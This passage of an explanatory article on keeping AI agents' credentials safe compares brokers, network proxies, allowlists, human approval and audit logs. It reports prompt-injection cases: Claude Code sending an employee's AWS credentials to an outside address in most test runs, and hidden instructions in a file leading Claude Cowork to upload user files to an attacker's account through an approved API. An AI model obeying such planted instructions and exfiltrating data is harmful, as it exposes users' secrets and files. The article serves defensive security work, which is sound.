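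Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 that shows why both controls matter. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Its routine set-up steps included an instruction to send the contents of the employee's AWS credentials file to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so there was little to mark it as suspicious, as in the METR theft.

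If the employee's AWS credentials had been in a broker, the file would have contained nothing to steal. Blocking unfamiliar network addresses would have stopped Claude from sending the file, though not from reading it. This is the more general protection because it would also have stopped Claude from sending the source code if a prompt had asked for that.

But an allowlist permits everything that an approved site can do. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to reach Anthropic's API. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

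Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. This works because the proxy checks whose account a request will use as well as where it is going. An operator with a GitHub broker should do the same, because an agent that can supply its own GitHub token may be able to upload private code to a stranger's repository without using the broker's credential.

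The products differ in whether they block outbound traffic by default. OpenAI's hosted containers have no outbound access until an administrator and the developer enable it, and fnox blocks every host that has no rule. Varlock lets traffic to such hosts through, and Deno's sandboxes, which use placeholders, leave outbound access unrestricted unless the developer sets an allowlist. Blocking by default is safer because a developer could reasonably assume that hiding the key also stops other data from leaving.

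An allowlist can also fail to block hosts that aren't on it. Anthropic warns that its lightweight sandbox checks only the destination name that a program supplies and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so a program can sometimes name an allowed host and reach a different one. Inspecting the traffic closes that gap but requires the same certificate arrangements as a credential proxy.

### Human approval and audit logs

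A broker can ask a person for approval before it sends a request that is hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion. Kenney and colleagues also recommend this for bulk exports and changes to live systems. This lets the person stop harmful requests that no fixed rule can identify, as long as they can see enough of each request to judge it.

People stop reading permission requests closely when they get too many. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests. It then added a sandbox in which the agent could work without asking, and the number of requests fell by 84%. Strict limits on ordinary actions therefore make approval more useful, because the remaining requests are more likely to deserve attention.

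*Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) proposes combining human approval with keys that stay in hardware. Each agent would have a separate key for each service. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do and could approve individual actions from another device. Software can't simply copy a key out of such hardware, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection could still request an action that looks harmless to a tired user.

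A broker's audit log helps investigators after a credential is stolen or misused. Every authenticated request passes through the broker, so the log can show which agent used which credential, even if the service records only one shared account. But like Vault's log, it doesn't show when hostile text caused a request. fnox records the method, the address and which secret was used, but never the content. This keeps sensitive data out of the log, but it also means investigators can't see what the agent sent.

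### What operators give up

Setting up a network proxy means installing its certificate and making every program connect through the proxy. Anthropic notes that some programs ignore the usual proxy settings, including JavaScript programs that use the standard web request function in Node.js. Such a program bypasses the proxy and has no working key, or can't connect at all if direct connections are blocked.

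Some services won't work through these tools. Varlock's proxy can't insert secrets into connections that require newer or specialised web protocols. fnox inserts secrets only in the headers of encrypted web requests and limits requests and responses to 10 MiB. An agent that connects directly to a database needs another method, such as a small program that runs an approved query and returns the result.

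A broker with defined actions avoids most of these problems, but someone has to write the actions. For an agent that produces the same sales report each week, writing them may take an afternoon. A coding agent may need a new service or command mid-task, and would then have to wait for a developer to add it. Jin and colleagues accept a similar drawback for SSH, where existing procedures that rely on forwarding have to change.

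These products are also changing quickly. Infisical has already deprecated its Agent Proxy in favour of Agent Vault. Existing services still work for now, but customers have to move them before Infisical removes Agent Proxy.

A broker saves work when a company replaces a key. With Infisical's proxy, the new value takes effect within a minute and nobody has to restart the agents. Since the agents never had the old key, nobody has to search their memories and logs for copies of it.

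A network proxy with strict rules is probably the best starting point for most companies, because existing agents can use it with few changes. Defined actions are worth the extra work where a single request could move money, publish software or delete records. Neither approach makes it safe to give the broker a more powerful credential than the task needs.
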